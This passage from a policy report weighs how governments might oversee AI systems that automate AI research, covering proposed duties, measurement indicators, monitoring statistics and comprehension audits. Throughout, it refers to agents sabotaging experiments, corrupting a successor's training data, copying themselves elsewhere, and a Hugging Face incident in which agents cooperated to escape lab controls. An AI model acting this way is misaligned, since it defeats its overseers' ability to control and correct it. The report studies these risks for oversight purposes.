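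Clymer and colleagues propose four minimum mitigations, which divide almost evenly between the two views. By the time agents do most of a company's research and engineering, the company should understand the safety-critical details of its models and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power. Both measures assume that automated research is a hazard in itself, so the case for them doesn't depend on research getting faster.

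Developers should have two measures in place before AI agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, for example by reaching them within a year. The first is telling their governments quickly about dangers that arise from AI-accelerated research, a duty that follows from the view that automated research raises other risks. The second, which both views support, is enough security to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing their software and to stop AI systems from copying themselves elsewhere.

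Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so developers are not obliged to adopt the mitigations. Productivity estimates by Anthropic's staff suggest that the company has already passed the first threshold. If so, it should already have the first two measures in place. The workshop warned in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

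In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues give policymakers a longer list of options, several of which are controls on the research. Independent bodies could evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them internally, or auditors could work inside the companies, much as US nuclear inspectors work at power plants. Developers might also have to monitor their automated research closely and run some systems on networks with no outside connection.

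Other options on the list would mainly help if automated AI research amplifies other risks. They include limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, funding for medical countermeasures, and ways to verify that companies or countries are keeping to an agreed pace. Chan and colleagues present all the options on the list as preparation for an intelligence explosion. Without one, the controls on research would still be useful, but the limits on capability growth would matter much less.

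Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, so such rules have at least some support inside the companies that would have to follow them. The paper also warns that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow down every company except its favourite.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, thought "pacing" was too vague and proposed a conditional version in response. The government would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power into safety research, defences for society, or making existing AI more widely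 available.

IFP acknowledges that automation could weaken human oversight, but it assesses the risks assuming that AI progress speeds up significantly. Its proposal therefore leans towards the amplifier view. Seven of its 23 recommendations aim to extend the US lead in AI, for example through tighter controls on chip exports, to give the country more time to manage the risks. The extra time would help only if the companies used it for safety.

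Moving resources into safety research could also leave the hazard in place, because agents doing that research may write the next model's training data, as the experiment with Sonnet 5 showed. IFP's incentives would need to come with human review of that data.

In an October 2026 RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues draw on both views. They warn that AI systems might improve faster than institutions can adapt, but also that, however fast AI improves, research agents' insider-level access is already a security problem. They look for policies that would work well across a range of possible futures. On their evidence, a company should at least restrict and record what its agents can change, as it would for employees with the same access.

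### The case for waiting

The policy writer Dean Ball opposes imposing safety standards on AI companies for now. His article *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* appeared in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident. He expects automated research to have large effects, and even in his most cautious scenario, noticeably better models might arrive every one or two months.

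Ball doubts that policymakers could write good standards for something so uncertain, and thinks trying would probably make safety practices worse. More advanced AI will also change which safeguards are possible and which ones people want. He concludes that the best available option is to trust the companies with the details, provided someone checks what they say.

Ball proposes auditing instead. A law that required companies to publish their accounts would create little trust if no auditors checked them, and Ball thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the same weakness. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted version requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire any.

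*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because they must publish their frameworks. That requirement offers little reassurance about the quarterly summaries, which are confidential. The paper also notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Outside assessment is therefore practical, at least when companies volunteer.

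On the hazard view, audits would not be enough, because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly. Laboratory B would pass an audit against its own framework. In Ball's analogy, financial auditors check accounts against shared accounting principles, which a private organisation writes under a federal regulator's supervision. AI auditors would need an equivalent, which does not yet exist, and Ball expects technologists to take the lead in writing it. His disagreement with people who want standards is therefore largely about who should write them and when.

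Waiting is also riskier if AI progresses quickly. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because normal policymaking would be too slow once it began. Ball's worry about bad rules applies most to detailed technical requirements, such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. It applies less to a simple duty to have a qualified person review a successor's training data, because that duty could stay in place as review methods improved.

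### Duties that both views support

The table shows how much each duty would help if only one of the two views were correct.

| Duty | If automated research only amplifies other risks | If the danger comes only from lost oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal research and incidents | Warn governments of rapid progress | Reveal unsupervised work |
| Outside audits | Check claims about pace and safeguards | Check who reviews the agents' work |
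| Security against theft and escape | Keeps dangerous models from criminals | Keeps agents from copying themselves elsewhere |
| Ability to pause research | Gives defenders more time | Stops flawed agents from training a successor |
| Limits on pace | Essential if defences cannot speed up | Help only if reviewers use the extra time |
| Safeguards and early access for defenders | Essential | Little help |
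| Approval before a model works on its successor | Little help, except as a delay | Essential |
| Human review of successors' training | Little help | Essential |
| Isolation of research agents | Helps mainly against theft | Essential |

Both views support the first four duties, but for different reasons, so a law could require all four and still address the concerns of only one view. For example, a company might report its test scores every month without mentioning that its agents now write the tests. It might also have excellent security against foreign hackers while letting its own agents change almost anything.

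A pause works differently under the two views. If laboratory B stops its agents because nobody has checked their work, the danger from B's research falls immediately, whatever its competitors do. If laboratory A stops to give vaccine makers more time, a competitor may reach the same capability a few months later, and the vaccine makers will have gained only those months.

The duties that only one view supports differ in how many developers they must cover. A single government or company can require people to review training data and expect some benefit. A limit on pace has to cover nearly every leading developer, including those in other countries. This is why IFP devotes six recommendations to technology for verifying compliance, and why Chan and colleagues want such tools ready before there is an agreement to verify.

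## What evidence would a regulator need under each view?

A company that objects to a regulatory duty will ask the regulator to show that it is necessary. If automated AI research is a hazard in itself, the evidence has to come from particular AI systems and the people who supervise them. If it raises other risks, the regulator has to know how fast AI is progressing, why, and whether hospitals, power companies and governments are keeping up.

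### What each view has to prove

A regulator who holds the hazard view needs evidence on whether a given system could set off a chain of events leading to catastrophe, for example by corrupting its successor's training data, and whether the company's safeguards would prevent this. Capability tests and records of past incidents help answer the first question. For the second, the company can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company would also have to show that its staff still understand the work.

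One incident can prove that something is possible. The Hugging Face attack, for example, showed that agents inside a laboratory can work together to get past its controls. A record with no known incidents proves much less, because the company may have missed some.

Suppose a company's monitors catch a tenth of its agents' attempts at sabotage and record five in one quarter. The true number is then about 50. The company improves the monitors until they catch half, and they record 15 in the next quarter. Recorded incidents have tripled, although the true number has fallen to about 30. A regulator cannot interpret either figure without knowing what share of attempts the monitors catch.

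*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that a company test its monitoring by telling a model to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a realistic copy of the company's systems, then counting how many attempts the monitors catch. But a model that is following instructions to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted. In related work, one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another team tries to find it, which comes close to testing whether people would notice a flaw in a successor model.

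Under the amplifier view, a regulator would need to show that AI progress has sped up, that automation caused the change, and that other risks rose as a result. Most of the evidence about those other risks lies outside AI companies. For example, a regulator might compare how long hospitals take to install a security fix with how soon AI models can exploit the flaw it repairs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes no indicator of how well prepared critical infrastructure operators are.

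Anterola and colleagues argue that a regulator may not need to prove the cause. That argument is enough to justify building vaccine factories, but not restricting research agents, because the restrictions would achieve little if the real cause was a large purchase of chips.

### No laboratory to compare with

Ideally, researchers would measure how automation affects AI progress by comparing two similar laboratories, one of which banned AI from its research. No leading company is likely to agree to such a ban, so researchers have to estimate how fast a company would have progressed without AI, during years when its computing power and staff were also growing.

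Suppose a company doubles its rate of progress in a year when it also buys many more chips. If the chips alone would have made progress 1.4 times as fast, something else must have sped it up by a further factor of about 1.4. If the chips alone would have made progress 1.9 times as fast, automation could have added only about another 5%.

Looking only at software improvements does not solve the problem, because some of them work better at larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that scaled up its training runs by that much would seem to have made its software about four times as efficient, even if nobody there had a new idea.

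Todd also suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a striking test result might come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Staff numbers are ambiguous too. Automation could shrink research teams, but it could also lead a company to hire more researchers, because AI can make each one more valuable while some tasks still need people.

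The amount of code is an even worse guide. A writer for Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code produces 2.6 million public code submissions a week on the hosting site GitHub, 4.5% of the total. Human review is the bottleneck at Anthropic, and code still waiting for it has not yet improved any model.

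Even an agreed figure for staff productivity would not settle how much AI speeds up a company's overall progress. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain, and the company calculated that its overall progress would double only with a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that calculation. If the figure means that people do their work that many times faster, the post's guess is that a fivefold gain would be enough, and it says a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would probably imply about eightfold. A company with a real fourfold gain could therefore be close to doubling its pace or far from it, depending on which conversion is right.

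Experiments inside a company could help. Researchers can assign tasks at random to people with and without AI, though this measures AI's effect on tasks, not on the company's progress. A company could also give a new model to half its research teams a month before the rest. The teams would still share code and results, so the comparison would be imperfect, but both halves would have the same managers and supply of chips.

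Better reporting would also narrow the range. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for research agents. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody systematically reports how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, a figure that would be more direct evidence than any count of code.

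### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. It groups them by collection method, not by the two views, so the middle column below is this report's judgement about which view each indicator mainly helps to test. The last column gives the paper's own feasibility rating.

| Indicator | View it mainly serves | Feasibility |
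|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Both | High |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Amplifier | Moderate |
| Planted sabotage, to test oversight | Hazard | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Hazard | High |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Amplifier | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Amplifier | High |
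| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Hazard | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Both | Moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Hazard | Low to moderate |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Hazard | Low to moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Both | Moderate to high |
| How a company divides its computing power | Amplifier | Moderate to high |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Amplifier | High |
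| What agents may do without approval | Hazard | Moderate to high |

All five indicators that mainly serve the amplifier view are at least moderately feasible to collect, but only two of the six for the hazard view are. A regulator who started with the easiest indicators would therefore learn more about speed than about oversight. Companies also have more reason to withhold some of the hazard indicators. Reports of defects or attempted sabotage could embarrass them, and reports on high-stakes decisions could reveal their strategy.

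Some indicators that are easy to measure are also easy to misread, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing power. If a company spends $80 million on computing power and $20 million on researchers, the share is 80%. If it then spends another $80 million on one large training run, the share rises to 89% without any change in who does the research.

Records of oversight can mislead in a similar way. Time-tracking software may log careful reading and careless approval as the same activity. A permission list may show that a person must approve each change to a training run, when in practice that person approves everything.

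Combining indicators helps a regulator judge whether human review works. The paper suggests recording how carefully people reviewed each piece of AI-generated work that later proved defective. If reviewed code failed as often as unreviewed code, the regulator would have reason to doubt the reviews. The company might reply that it reviews the riskiest code most carefully, so a fair comparison would need code of similar difficulty.

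Most of the indicators also lag behind events, and a small change in one can reflect a large change in pace. If agents do 98% of a company's research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes 50 times faster. If the agents' share then rises one point to 99%, the work goes 100 times faster. CSET also warns that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

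### Anthropic's index as an instrument

Anthropic's figure of 26% for the research that Claude "leads" comes from its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and scored the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. "Leads" means AL4. At AL3, people direct the work closely.

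Anthropic used its own models to assign the scores. That makes it practical to rate many records, but a small bias could change the result. Suppose the true share at AL4 was 20% and another 75% of the work was at AL3. If the models wrongly scored 8% of the AL3 work as AL4, the index would be 26%.

A constant bias could not easily explain the rise in the index, because the March reading was only 1% and the same error could have affected very little of the work then. A bias that changes over time is a greater worry. Anthropic might switch to a newer model as the rater, or agents might write more of the records and overstate their own contributions. A rater from the same family of models might accept those claims too readily.

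People could check Claude's ratings by scoring a random sample of tasks without seeing how Claude rated them. With 400 tasks, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points. Engadget reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could build the same index with their own data and have a third party validate it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

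Even a perfectly accurate index would provide little evidence about the hazard view. At AL4, a person has to supervise, correct and approve the work but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, does not have to understand it. The careful laboratory A and the careless laboratory B could therefore both report 26%.

Anthropic's figures on monitoring are more relevant to oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked more than 20,000.

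A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand were flagged, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. People therefore saw roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this channel. That could be adequate if the monitors pick out the right 50. A low blocking rate cannot show whether they do, because it could result from either well-behaved agents or monitors that miss bad behavior. A regulator would therefore also want to know how well the monitors catch planted sabotage.

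Anthropic also reported that, in one week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says this computing power went to safety monitoring, but Mint says it went to safety work in general. A regulator would need to know which description is correct, because monitors watch for sabotage by agents, while research on misuse safeguards mainly reduces the risks that automation may amplify.

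### Asking people to explain the work

None of these figures measures whether anyone understands what the agents have built. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, which would test understanding directly, much like a doctoral thesis defense.

An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the way a company trains its models, which might include the work of hundreds of agents. The auditor would study it without telling the staff responsible, then call them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer the auditor's questions.

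The staff would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and to know the results well. They would not have to explain the model's internal workings, since nobody in the industry can do that well. No single person would have to know everything, as long as someone could answer questions about each important part. The auditor would try to judge what the staff understood when they approved the work, excluding anything they learned later to prepare for the audit.

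The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the company would have to stop developing that piece of work and pause the release or internal use of any system that depended on it until the staff had fixed the problem. A department that failed repeatedly could lose its permission to release anything.

Auditors could detect widespread gaps in staff's understanding of the work with a modest sample. If staff didn't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If they didn't understand 5% of it, the same chance would require 90 audits. A random sample could still miss a single badly understood change to the safety tests, so auditors would also have to choose some cases by risk.

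Nobody had tried these audits when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal. They suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' initial training. The pilot would have no power to stop any work. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. One remedy might be to audit a few people who had not worked on the project. If these people passed after an evening's reading, the audits would need to be harder.

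The case for trying it rests partly on data from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments, that increase alone would have cut the rate to about 35%. They may be paying as much attention as before but spreading it over almost three times as much code. Each line still gets less review, though open-source projects differ in many ways from the leading companies.

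Passing an audit could establish that a laboratory's staff, unlike those at laboratory B, are in a position to look for flaws in a model. It would not prove that the model was safe, because staff can understand every decision they made and still miss a flaw.

### Who checks the companies

In May 2026, a critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold complained that no outside organisation had evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. The critic said that outside bodies, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities.

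OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published safety report on the model, does include evidence on research ability. Chan and colleagues cite its finding that the model failed some research-debugging tasks that experienced people could complete. But those tasks were OpenAI's own, so the result does not resolve the critic's complaint.

METR's frontier risk report, also from May 2026, brought more outside scrutiny, but it covered several companies' internal use of AI during February and March, not one model's self-improvement rating. According to the report, as cited by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI said that practically every part of the company used AI assistance, and Google said that almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas used AI to some degree. Neither statement includes a number that a regulator could compare with next year's.

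Outside evaluators have since looked more closely at individual companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured how much faster its models were improving, which is relevant to the amplifier view. The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack is relevant to the hazard view, but took place after the agents had escaped their controls. Neither is an independent check on each new model before a company uses it for research.

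Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing whether staff understand the work.

Evaluators' independence is also a problem. An evaluator with only a few possible clients, any of which can withdraw access, has a reason to soften its criticism. Evaluators would find it easier to report bad news if a regulator chose them and the company could not replace them.

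### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The evidence will often be too weak to settle a dispute, and when it is, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. In the example of laboratory B, experts could not tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

On the hazard view, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, which decides what its agents may do and has the logs, the training data and the staff who could explain them. A regulator without these might have to wait for a disaster to prove its case. Bodkin and colleagues similarly argue that people should have to oversee any AI system that improves AI until there is a strong safety case for removing that oversight.

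Before a developer has to show that its safeguards work, the regulator should have to show that the developer's AI agents can change a successor's training data or safety tests without approval. A list of the agents' permissions might be enough evidence. Without this requirement, the rule would cover every company whose programmers use a chatbot.

The standard of evidence must also be one that a careful developer can meet. Nobody can prove that a model has no hidden flaws, but a company could show, for example, that its reviewers found 58 of 60 deliberately planted flaws and that its staff passed their comprehension audits.

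On the amplifier view, a regulator cannot expect a developer to prove that hospitals are ready for the next model. A limit on the pace of research would also delay new medicines and other benefits, so the government proposing it should have to show that defences are not keeping up with the risks. The more harm a mistaken policy would do, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Extra vaccine capacity would be useful in an ordinary epidemic, so fairly weak evidence could justify building it, but a government should need much stronger evidence to halt training across an industry.

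A regulator would find it hard to establish what caused a speed-up in AI progress, because the developer holds the records. If the regulator had to prove that automation was responsible, it might still be collecting evidence when the next model arrived. A law could instead presume that automation was the cause once progress passed a set pace. The developer could then avoid limits on its research agents by showing that new chips or staff explained the increase.
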